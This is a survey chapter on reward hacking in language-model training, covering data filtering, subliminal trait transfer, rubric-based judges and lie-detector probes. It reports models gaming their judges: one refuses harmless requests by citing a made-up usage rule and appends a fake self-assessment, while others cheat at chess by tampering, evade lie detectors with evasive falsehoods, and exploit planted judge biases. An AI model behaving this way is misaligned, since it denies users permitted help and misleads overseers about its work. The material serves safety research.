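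Keeping the reward model fixed and correcting its faults as they appear takes fewer resources than updating it. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing. When they used the fixed reward model alone, the score kept rising while results on outside benchmarks eventually fell. Habits that the reward model favoured spread to most answers, and even to the trained model's private reasoning, which the reward model didn't score. In their method, a language model periodically reads the latest answers and writes penalties for any bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. This allowed training to continue for longer and improved benchmark results. The advantage remained after they retrained the reward model on the habits they had found, which suggests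 that one round of repairs leaves other faults to exploit.

All of this depends on where the corrections come from. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, warn that a model and its evaluator can adapt to each other until they share the same blind spots. Human raters have blind spots too: Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand, trained on people's judgments, that learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball. More comparisons from the same raters, watching from the same angle, would have rewarded the same behavior.

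## Filtering training data with a fixed classifier

To filter training data, developers score a collection of documents with a fixed classifier, discard those above a threshold, and train a new model on the rest. The people who wrote the documents never see the scores, so they don't keep rewording a document until it passes. A model trained against a reward model, by contrast, changes in response to the scores it receives.

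In s = p + e, each document's error e is fixed before filtering begins. The filter favours documents whose errors happen to lower their scores, much as best-of-n sampling favours answers whose errors raise theirs. But filtering doesn't search for new errors, so the classifier misses documents at about the rate that a test on similar documents would predict.

Suppose that 1% of a million documents are toxic, and that the filter catches 95% of these and wrongly discards 2% of the others.

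| | Before | Discarded | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 |
| Not toxic | 990,000 | 19,800 | 970,200 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 29,300 | 970,700 |

After filtering, about one document in 1,900 is toxic, instead of one in 100. The filter also discarded 19,800 harmless documents, two thirds of everything it removed. If writers had reworded the 9,500 discarded toxic documents until they passed, all 10,000 toxic documents would have stayed in. The classifier would flag nothing in either the filtered collection or the reworded one, so we couldn't tell them apart by its score.

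The filter also applies little optimization pressure. Keeping a fraction q of the documents moves the distribution by log(1/q) nats, which is 0.03 nats here, compared with 5.9 for picking the best of 1,000 answers.

The 95% is only an average. If 400 of the toxic documents are in Portuguese and the classifier was trained only on English, it could miss all 400 and still catch 95% overall. A stricter threshold helps with borderline cases but discards more harmless documents. If it catches 99% of the toxic documents and discards 10% of the harmless ones, it leaves 100 toxic documents and throws away 99,000 harmless ones.

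Even a few passages that the classifier misses can matter. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data of language models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. When they added random errors to an accurate classifier's labels, even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective. They also point out that models can learn from short passages in otherwise harmless documents. GPT-2, for example, learned some French from phrases quoted in the English pages it was trained on.

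Rathi and Radford therefore compared removing whole documents with removing single tokens (words or pieces of words). After document filtering, their largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. After token filtering, it did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

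### Keeping a model ignorant of dangerous facts

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop a language model from learning facts related to biological weapons. They used another language model to list technical terms from 24,453 relevant documents. The strict filter discarded every document that contained at least two of the terms, or 8.42% of documents in the main training stage. A milder version sent such documents to a second classifier during the final stage, which kept nearly half of them. The researchers then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data.

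They tested the models on a public multiple-choice benchmark. Always picking the longest of the four options scored 46%, so a model could do well without knowing any biology. To correct for this, they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and they ran a second test in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on ordinary multiple choice, but showed no clear loss of general knowledge.

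O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the filtered models on text about the forbidden topics. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of this text, over ten times as much as models whose developers had added safeguards after training. Retraining on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a safeguard that scrambles a trained model's activations on hazardous text, but it did not change the filtered models' scores.

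The Wikipedia result is the better evidence of removal because, as in Deeb and Roger's test, the model couldn't have learned the missing facts from the retraining text. But the filter's terms, the retraining text and the test questions all came from the same benchmark project, so the tests are most informative about the topics the filter was built to catch.

Other experiments suggest that filtering provides less resistance to retraining. Rathi and Radford found that their largest document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much retraining as an unlearned one to match the unfiltered model on medical text. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a filtered model with a billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens, and it matched the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers after only 100,000 tokens of retraining. Part of the contrast with *Deep Ignorance* probably comes from how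 recovery was measured. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, but it needs particular facts to answer questions.

Glarou and Jaggi also slowed relearning. At regular intervals during the original training, they added a step that made the model worse at predicting some of the discarded documents. The model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. Ordinary training used the filtered data in both cases, so the speed of relearning depends on more than whether the model ever learned the material.

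*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows that, for the *Deep Ignorance* models, rewriting some of a model's attention weights without changing its outputs can alter which model recovers more slowly under a given attack. Slow recovery therefore doesn't prove that the information is missing. The paper also shows that if the safe and harmful documents are drawn independently and the filter removes every harmful one, the trained weights contain no information about the harmful documents. The model may still be able to do the harmful task using what it learned from the safe ones.

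### What filtering didn't prevent

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous facts supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking made it harder for models to use the abstracts, but no defence they tested withstood retraining combined with a supplied abstract. A person with a search engine can therefore find the facts that filtering removed and give them to the model.

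Filtering also seems to remove tendencies less durably than facts. O'Brien and colleagues found that models another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content did not consistently resist harmful retraining better than unfiltered models. They suspect this is because scientific facts are precise and appear in few documents, while a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or to try to help with a harmful request. Welbl and colleagues found that filtering can make a model less toxic, but retraining may still bring the toxicity back.

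*No Safe Dose* (2026) found something similar with image generators. A generator trained only on web images that a filter had not flagged still produced unsafe images 23.1% of the time. Fine-tuning on a new collection raised the rate for every training mixture, although four separate judges had labelled the whole collection safe. The filter may have missed some unsafe images, but a generator may also be able to combine harmless elements into a picture the filter would have rejected.

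### Subliminal learning

A filter can remove everything a reader would recognize as a sign of a trait, and a model trained on the remaining data can still acquire that trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers, then trained a second model, the student, on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it tended to say owls. The effect also occurred when the training data was code or written reasoning instead of numbers.

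The student acquired the preference when it and the teacher started from the same base model, but not when the teacher was a version of GPT-4.1 and the student a Qwen model. A short calculation in the spirit of Cloud and colleagues' theoretical analysis suggests why. Let Δ be a small change in the base model's weights that gives the teacher its trait, and let J describe how the model's outputs on the number prompts respond to its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η sets the step size. The overlap between this change and Δ is

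Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. Unless the trait has no effect at all on the numbers, the step takes the student partly in the direction that gave the teacher its trait, whatever the prompts are about. A different base model has different weights, so the argument no longer applies.

A prompt made the teacher prefer owls, without any change to its weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that such a prompt acts much like adding one fixed vector to the model's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. When they removed this vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the students picked up almost none of the trait. They argue that the trait rarely passes between different models because each model represents concepts along different directions.

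Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether the numbers have an overlooked meaning. A teacher that loves owls might favor numbers that people associate with owls. Random noise in the weights should weaken such learned associations. But when they gave teacher and student the same noisy weights, the effect grew by a factor of 1.9 in one model and 1.3 in another. This suggests that much of the signal comes from accidental connections in the shared weights.

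The signal doesn't have to be visible in any single document either. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often the teacher began an answer with each number. In small Pythia models, these lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference. In OLMo models they passed on 5% to 36%, so the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt probably matters more there. If a teacher writes "087" in 3% of its lists and an unbiased model does so in 2%, a filter that reads one list at a time can't detect the difference.

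### How robust the effect is

Later experiments have reproduced subliminal learning many times, but its strength varies greatly. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depended on the size of the *LoRA adapter*, a small set of extra weights that developers often train instead of the whole model. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same system prompt as in training and in 12.9% when tested without one, compared with 8.9% before training.

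Tang and colleagues got the effect when they trained all the weights of a small model, so it doesn't require adapters. They also found that the effect was much stronger when teacher and student shared a base model, though it sometimes appeared when they didn't. When a Pythia teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did, and the typical gap over a matched control was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, those figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

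The effect extends beyond favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) steered a teacher to cheat at a chess game that a model could win only by tampering with the game. Students trained on the teacher's number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers that hadn't been steered to cheat. In another experiment, a teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its students, also trained only on numbers, answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for other prompts.

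Those students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain much more information than the finished text. When Dubiński and colleagues used only the text, a student needed millions of number lists to pick up the French habit, and the habit's rate peaked at 17.0%. In a letter-counting experiment, text alone was enough. Training on answers to unrelated questions raised a student's accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%, though a student from a different model family gained nothing.

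*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) examined models that process both text and images. After training on numbers alone, 53 of 56 students represented unrelated images as closer to the teacher's trait. In the two cases tested, the shift was about as large when the teacher hated the trait as when it loved it.

### What the classifier can read

In both *Deep Ignorance* and the owl experiment, the filter was fixed and the source of the documents got no feedback from it. The outcomes differ because of how the documents carry the unwanted property. A document that teaches a fact about a virus normally has to state it in words, so a classifier can find most such documents. The owl preference is carried by a pattern of numbers that mainly affects models with the same base weights. The number lists contain almost no usable information about owls for a classifier that reads text, but plenty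 for a student that shares the teacher's base weights. If the worked example used these lists, the catch rate would be close to zero instead of 95%, and a stricter threshold wouldn't help.

Most filtering falls somewhere between these cases. Rathi and Radford note that a classifier finds text *about* a subject, while the developer wants to remove any text that improves the model's ability in that subject. Some of that text may not mention the subject.

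A second text classifier is therefore a poor check on data that another model wrote. Cloud and colleagues had language models examine the number lists, and none identified the trait. Testing the trained student is more informative, especially if it is compared with a control student trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers. The base model's gradients may also help reveal the bias. When Hadley and Gultepe biased the teacher by adding a vector to its activations, the base model's average gradients on the resulting numbers correlated with that vector, but its activations did not.

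Another risk is that a filter built from a biased model could add one trait to the data while removing another, even if people wrote all of the data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that selects existing preference data by how well it agrees with a teacher model told to have some trait. Tang and colleagues cite experiments in which preferences passed between different model families through filtered text, including text chosen in this way.

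## Training against a language-model judge

In reinforcement learning, unlike in data filtering, every score affects what the model writes next. The score increasingly comes from a language model, which developers use to judge tasks without an answer key, such as giving medical advice or writing essays. They can tell this judge in plain words what to look for, whereas a reward model has to learn it from people's choices. But the judge also reads the answer as text, so wording in the answer may sway its verdict.

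### Scoring with a rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied judges that score answers with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. The judge marks each criterion as met (g = 1) or not met (g = 0). Criteria with a positive weight w describe what the answer should contain, and those with a negative weight describe what it should avoid. The reward is

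R = [Σ₊ w·g + Σ₋ |w|·(1 − g)] / Σ |w|,

where Σ₊ runs over the positive weights and Σ₋ over the negative ones.

Suppose someone asks about a drug's side effects. The rubric gives a weight of 5 to naming at least three side effects, 3 to suggesting a pharmacist, and −2 to inventing a dosage. An answer that names two side effects, suggests a pharmacist and gives no dosage should earn (3 + 2)/10 = 0.5. If the judge wrongly counts two side effects as three, the answer earns 1.0. This mistake is called *verifier error*, since the judge is also known as a verifier.

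Now suppose the answer does name three side effects but also falsely says that the drug is safe with alcohol. Even a perfect judge would give it 1.0, because the rubric doesn't mention alcohol (*rubric omission*).

If r is the score that a perfect reading of the rubric would give, the judge's total error is

e = s − p = (s − r) + (r − p).

A more accurate judge reduces only the first part. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Checking the Checkers* from their survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards.

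### One judge for training, three for checking

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on medical and science questions. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, in one pair of runs and gpt-oss-120b, a stronger OpenAI model that costs more to run, in the other. Three checkers from different developers, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the results but were not used in training. On answers from the original model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the checkers' majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92.1% in both subjects.

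To measure how much of the model's progress was false, the researchers compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart. Let N be 1 if the judge credits a criterion now but didn't at the previous checkpoint, and let J be 1 if all three checkers reject it. The *exploitation rate* is

Σ w·N·J / Σ w·N,

summed over all the criteria for 300 test prompts. If the judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and all three checkers reject four of them, the rate is 40%. A criterion that only two checkers reject doesn't count, so the rate is a cautious estimate.

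| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, most of the newly credited criteria were eventually false credit. That share can rise because the model earns more false credit or less real credit, and the checkers' scores suggest that real progress had stopped. In medicine, their score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising. Training therefore removed some of the poor quality, but less than the judge's score implied. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 percentage points, so the problem isn't limited to small models.

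The rates for gpt-oss-120b are harder to interpret. It did about as well as the individual checkers when both were compared with medical experts' verdicts, so some of its disagreements with the checkers may be the checkers' mistakes.

The false credits fell into three groups of similar size. In 36.0% of cases, the judge credited an answer that met only part of a multi-part criterion. In 34.6%, it credited something the answer only implied, and in 29.4% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as gpt-oss-120b, but in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that rubric grading in general has these weaknesses. But both judges come from OpenAI, which could also explain the similar proportions.

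The researchers also found a way to tell when to stop training without using the checkers' scores. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, had it write answers, and measured how much less probable those answers were without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns to write the same way without seeing the rubric. In all four runs, the difference closely followed the checkers' score and was smallest within 100 steps of that score's peak. GPT-4o-mini's score didn't show when to stop, because it kept rising until the end of training or nearly so. But the new measure treats answers written to the rubric as ideal, so it can't detect what the rubric leaves out.

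### When the rubric is incomplete

Using a strong judge didn't make the answers better overall. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three checkers to compare answers from the medical model trained with gpt-oss-120b with the original model's. The checkers preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when they didn't.

The checkers also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric. Completeness improved from 4.56 to 5.63, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00, conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80, and overall quality from 4.91 to 3.89. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

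The rubrics encouraged this, because about 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and only 8.6% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. As answers to a prompt met more presence criteria, they also contained more false claims, mostly because they made more claims overall, and the proportion that were false didn't rise. These are correlations, and the researchers didn't retrain the model with a more balanced rubric to test the cause.

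The comparison without the rubric wasn't neutral either. Its instructions told the checkers to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, which favours the original model. That can explain some of the loss in overall quality but doesn't easily explain the drop in factual correctness. The judge's strength still mattered, since the loss of overall quality in medicine was less than half as large with gpt-oss-120b as with GPT-4o-mini.

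An outside benchmark can miss this problem if it uses the same kind of rubric. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, exposed GPT-4o-mini's errors. Scores on it peaked at 0.293 and fell to 0.277 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but reached 0.319 and stayed near that level with gpt-oss-120b. However, presence criteria also carry 76.1% of HealthBench's weight. When the checkers rated the gpt-oss-120b run's HealthBench answers without a rubric, overall quality had dropped from 4.64 to 4.41, even though the benchmark score had risen.

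### When training fools the checker too

In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the checkers found errors that the training judge had missed. But in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the checker gave excellent scores to useless answers.

They followed Gao and colleagues' design, in which one strong model labels the judges' training data and later checks the results. They used gpt-oss-120b as the strong model and had it score answers from 0 to 9. They then trained two kinds of smaller judges on its labels. *Non-reasoning judges* gave a score immediately, while *reasoning judges* first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating gpt-oss-120b's. The researchers used each judge to train language models for up to 1,200 steps, and gpt-oss-120b scored the results on 1,000 new prompts.

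Training against non-reasoning judges led to ordinary overoptimization. Most of the trained models eventually got the highest possible score from their judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed the fall, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it at any of the four strengths tested.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, gpt-oss-120b's score also rose, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. The scores alone suggest that training against these judges taught the model to write well.

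One of the trained models, based on Llama-3.1-8B, refused harmless requests, such as one for a short essay about good habits, and cited a usage rule it had made up to fit the request. It then marked its answer as finished and added what looked like a separate assessment, which called the refusal correct. The researchers inspected more than 100 outputs, and all of them used this strategy. In the reasoning they published for one example, gpt-oss-120b treated the invented rule as real and concluded that refusing was right. Its instructions already told it to give very low scores to answers crafted to win high ones, and further warnings about this trick didn't help.

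The trick also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed rival. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge. The Llama model scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on a set of hard technical prompts. A second Llama model, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts. It added requirements to the user's request and then met them, and GPT-4.1 tended to mark the rival down for not meeting requirements the user had never set.

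GPT-4.1 is a different model from gpt-oss-120b, with different instructions and prompts, so the trick doesn't depend on one judge's quirks. Both are OpenAI models, though, so the result doesn't show how well the trick would work on another developer's judge. The trick also didn't emerge equally in every model, since those trained from two Qwen models did less well on the benchmark.

The result casts some doubt on the strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, also gpt-oss-120b. Its exploitation rate stayed steady throughout the run, which ended before step 500. Training steps in the two studies aren't equivalent, but a model may need a long search to find a trick that works on a strong judge, and the rate may look stable until then.

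### Why copying the checker's reasoning made it easier to fool

The trained models never received a score from gpt-oss-120b during training, so they must have learned to fool it by fooling a similar judge. The table compares the judges. Agreement with gpt-oss-120b is on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Agreement with the checker | Checker's final score for the trained models |
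|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | low |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics written by the checker | 89.7 | low |
| 4B, reasoning learned from scores alone | 85.1 | low |
| 8B, reasoning learned from scores alone | 86.0 | low |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the checker | 85.9 | high |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the checker | 89.3 | high |

The last two judges had both learned how the checker reached its verdicts. Agreement with the checker on ordinary answers doesn't explain the difference, because the 4B judge with copied reasoning agreed less often than either 14B judge, and barely more often than the 4B judge that had learned to reason from scores alone. Reasoning by itself doesn't explain it either, since the judges in the third and fourth rows also reasoned.

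The most likely explanation is that judges trained on the checker's reasoning also learned its mistakes. Many different rules give the right scores for ordinary answers but disagree on strange ones, so a judge that learns only from scores makes its own mistakes on strange answers. The trained model learns to exploit those mistakes, but the checker doesn't share them, so the checker's score falls. A judge that has copied the checker's reasoning will tend to make the same mistakes as the checker. For example, it checks whether a rule forbids the request and accepts the answer's claim that one does. An output that exploits this step raises both scores. This is similar to how adversarial examples transfer between image classifiers that have learned the same patterns.

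Liu and colleagues also varied the length of the checker's reasoning used to train 8B judges, with three levels of effort averaging about 43, 200 and 982 tokens. Models trained against the judges given the briefest reasoning lost the most under the checker, and those trained against the judges given the longest did best. They conclude that detailed supervision of the reasoning is important for a good judge. That is true if the aim is to get high scores from gpt-oss-120b. But the judges whose models ended with low scores were more useful for telling whether the answers were good, because the checker could still detect what those models had learned to do.

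### Which flaws a model finds

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the outcome of training depends less on a judge's error rate than on whether the model can learn to trigger the errors. If a judge accepts 20% of bad answers and rejects 10% of good ones at random, a good answer receives an average reward of 0.9 and a bad one 0.2, so training is slower but still favours good answers. In one experiment they describe, a model scored 72.02% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% after training with correct rewards. In another, the word "python" triggered undeserved passes, and accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%.

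With real judges, many biases act at once and nobody knows the true quality of the answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues therefore planted their own biases in an environment called CHERRL (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The reward was a normal judge's score plus 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature: certain words, a phrase of blessing, praise for the answer itself, or a particular format. This let the researchers track the normal score and the bonus separately.

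The experiments tested each of the four features on two datasets, one of medical questions and one of detailed instructions. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus while the normal score stalled or fell. Exploitation began as early as step 68, for blessings in medical answers, and as late as step 478, for self-praise in the instruction task.

How soon a feature took hold depended on how strongly it was associated with good answers early in training, measured by an odds ratio. If a feature appears in 20% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, its odds are 0.25 and 0.11, and the ratio is about 2.25. A ratio of 1 means no association. Features with ratios close to 1 took hold between steps 68 and 116, while self-praise, with ratios of 0.53 and 0.57, took more than 450 steps. Training reinforces everything in a successful answer, so a feature that accompanies success spreads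 even before the bonus has much effect. There were only six runs, but the order was the same within each dataset. This suggests that a model first finds the flaws that look most like quality, which are also the ones a developer is least likely to notice.

Another language-model judge may not detect the damage. After training on instructions with the self-praise bonus, the model scored 23.7% on a strict test of instruction following, compared with 33.3% after training without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, which relies on a language-model judge, it scored 10.5 with the bonus and 8.5 without it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the planted habits happened to be ones that judge scores highly.

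Comparing early and late outputs works better than examining one step at a time. An automated agent received the prompts, outputs, rubrics and total scores from each run, but not the separate normal score. It detected the exploitation in all six runs and placed its start within 16 steps in five of them. Two monitors that examined each step separately missed the exploitation in three runs each.

### Changing the rubric at every step

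A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcuts throughout training. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the rubric less predictable by ignoring a random selection of its criteria, typically 30% to 50%, at each step. The judge scores all answers to a prompt in that step on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

Dropping criteria barely changes the average direction of training, but it adds noise to some advantages more than others. If the rubric drops each criterion with probability f, an answer's lead over its group shrinks on average by the factor 1 − f, and the variance of that lead is

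f(1 − f) Σ w²δ²,

where δ is the answer's lead on a single criterion. Take f = 0.5 and two answers that each lead by 4 points. The first owes its lead to one criterion worth 4 points, and the second to four criteria worth 1 point each. Both leads average 2 points after dropout, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second. A trick that satisfies a single criterion therefore gets a less reliable reward than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

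GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the checker. Without criterion dropout, the judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter model on a hard set of medical questions rose to 72%, while the checker's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. On science questions, the checker's score fell from its peak by 21.5 points by step 600 without dropout, and by 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Dropout raised the checker's average score over the last 200 steps from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine, but hardly changed the peaks.

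Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it, as one would expect, because it leaves the average reward for a shortcut in place. Dropping similar criteria together helped further. If three criteria reward the same thing and each is dropped independently half the time, all three disappear only one time in eight, but if they are dropped as a block, they all disappear half the time. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated a model's answers made the decline worse, and the checker's score in medicine ended up lower than with no intervention.

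Dropout can't add a criterion that the full rubric lacks, because every selection is drawn from that rubric. The experiment couldn't measure the effect of missing criteria, because the checker also graded with rubrics.

### Penalizing one bias can strengthen another

The obvious remedy for an omission is to add a penalty. If a judge encourages long answers, a developer can subtract points for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested this with an ordinary fixed reward model instead of a rubric judge. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on

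reward − λ · (number of tokens)/100,

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. As λ rose, the average answer shortened from 204 tokens to 170, so the penalty did its job. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 0.56 to 0.41, while the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. With λ = 0, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the change.

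Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*, in which optimization pressure moves from the penalized feature to another that the reward model also scores highly. Length and confidence are linked because hedges take up space, and reward models tend to score answers higher without them. Stated confidence rose only slightly, however, and most of the growing overconfidence came from answers getting worse while the model's confidence in them did not fall.

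The usual tests of a penalty can't detect this. Developers typically score a fixed set of answers before and after the correction and check that length no longer predicts reward. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed on such a set can distinguish removing a bias from moving it elsewhere, even if the true quality of every answer is known, because the result of training also depends on the starting model. Suppose one model's short answers are as careful as its long ones, while another's short answers are mostly confident guesses. The same length penalty makes the first model brief and the second overconfident, yet the fixed set and its scores are identical in both cases.

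Results on a fixed set of answers can be misleading. Across all the answers in one such set, a published correction for length bias cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But when Lamparth and colleagues used the corrected scores to choose among several answers to the same mathematics problem, the correlation was larger than before the correction for four of the five reward models they tried.

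To tell the outcomes apart, developers have to optimize against the corrected reward and then measure true quality and other features in the resulting outputs. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported all of this. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A good result would still cover only the tracked features. For example, few developers would have thought to track invented usage rules before Liu and colleagues read their model's outputs.

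## Activation probes in training: a lie detector and a hallucination detector

A language-model judge receives only a model's written output, so it can rate a convincing false statement as true. A probe uses the activations inside a model as it processes the text, which can indicate that a statement is false even when the wording doesn't. Researchers who test linear erasure use probes only to measure the result, but a probe's score can also be part of the training signal. Two research teams used probes this way to make language models more truthful. In one study, many of the trained models lied in most of their answers. In the other, false claims fell by more than half.

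### A lie detector that assists the labellers

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) considers a developer with two kinds of labellers. Cheap labellers miss lies and prefer them to the truth, while expensive labellers recognize and reject every lie. To save money, the developer runs a lie detector on every answer and sends only the flagged ones to the expensive labellers.

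The experiment replaced the labellers with fixed rewards: 1 for a truthful answer, −1 for a lie the detector caught, and 2 for a lie it missed. The usual formula for reward models converts these rewards into choices, with a missed lie chosen over the truth 73% of the time and a caught lie 12% of the time. A reward model was trained on these choices, and its scores were then used to train the language model.

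The training data came from DolusChat, which Cundy and Gleave built for the purpose. Each of its roughly 65,000 questions comes with background facts, a truthful answer and a lie that contradicts the facts. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to underage users, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, while the lie denies it.

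The lie detector was a linear probe, trained on 5% of the data, on a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. It gave each answer a probability of being a lie, and the developer chose the cutoff. A cutoff that wrongly flagged about 0.1% of truthful answers caught roughly 68% of lies, and one that wrongly flagged 1% caught roughly 91%. The probe read the activations of the original model, not those of the model in training, and was used only to label the data.

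These rewards imply a break-even detection rate. If the detector catches a share t of lies, the average lie earns

t · (−1) + (1 − t) · 2 = 2 − 3t.

The truth always gets a reward of 1, while a lie gets 2 − 3t on average, where t is the fraction of lies the detector catches. Telling the truth therefore has the higher average reward when t exceeds one third. A detector that catches 70% of lies brings the average reward for lying down to −0.1, so training should easily favor honesty.

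### Why models lied far above the break-even rate

When the model trained on its own sampled answers, it ended up lying in over 85% of them unless the detector caught more than roughly 70% to 75% of the lies in the dataset. The original model had lied in 22% of its answers, typically when the background facts said that outsiders had taken control of it or when the lie was harmless. GPT-4o graded the answers, and its verdicts agreed with human labels 91% of the time. They did not affect the rewards.

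Training can favour the kinds of lie that the detector tends to miss, but the break-even calculation assumes that the model tells the same kinds of lie as those in the dataset. Suppose the detector catches 70% of ordinary lies but only 10% of lies in a certain style. A lie in that style gets an average reward of 2 − 0.3 = 1.7, well above the reward for telling the truth. The detection rate has to stay above one third for the lies that the trained model ends up telling, and a test on the original dataset can't measure that rate.

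An example of such a style comes from a question about a virtual museum. The museum has an exhibit on the environmental record of a company called PioneerTech, and according to the background facts, the exhibit's claims are made up. A visitor asks whether anyone has verified them independently. The detector gave a plain "yes" a probability of lying above 0.9999, and the same lie in rhyme or in Russian scored almost as high. A few small edits that made the lie true lowered the probability to practically zero, so the detector responded mainly to whether the answer was false. But a trained model replied that the company's goals were part of its "verified corporate strategies" and needed no independent verification, and this false answer scored only 0.0006.

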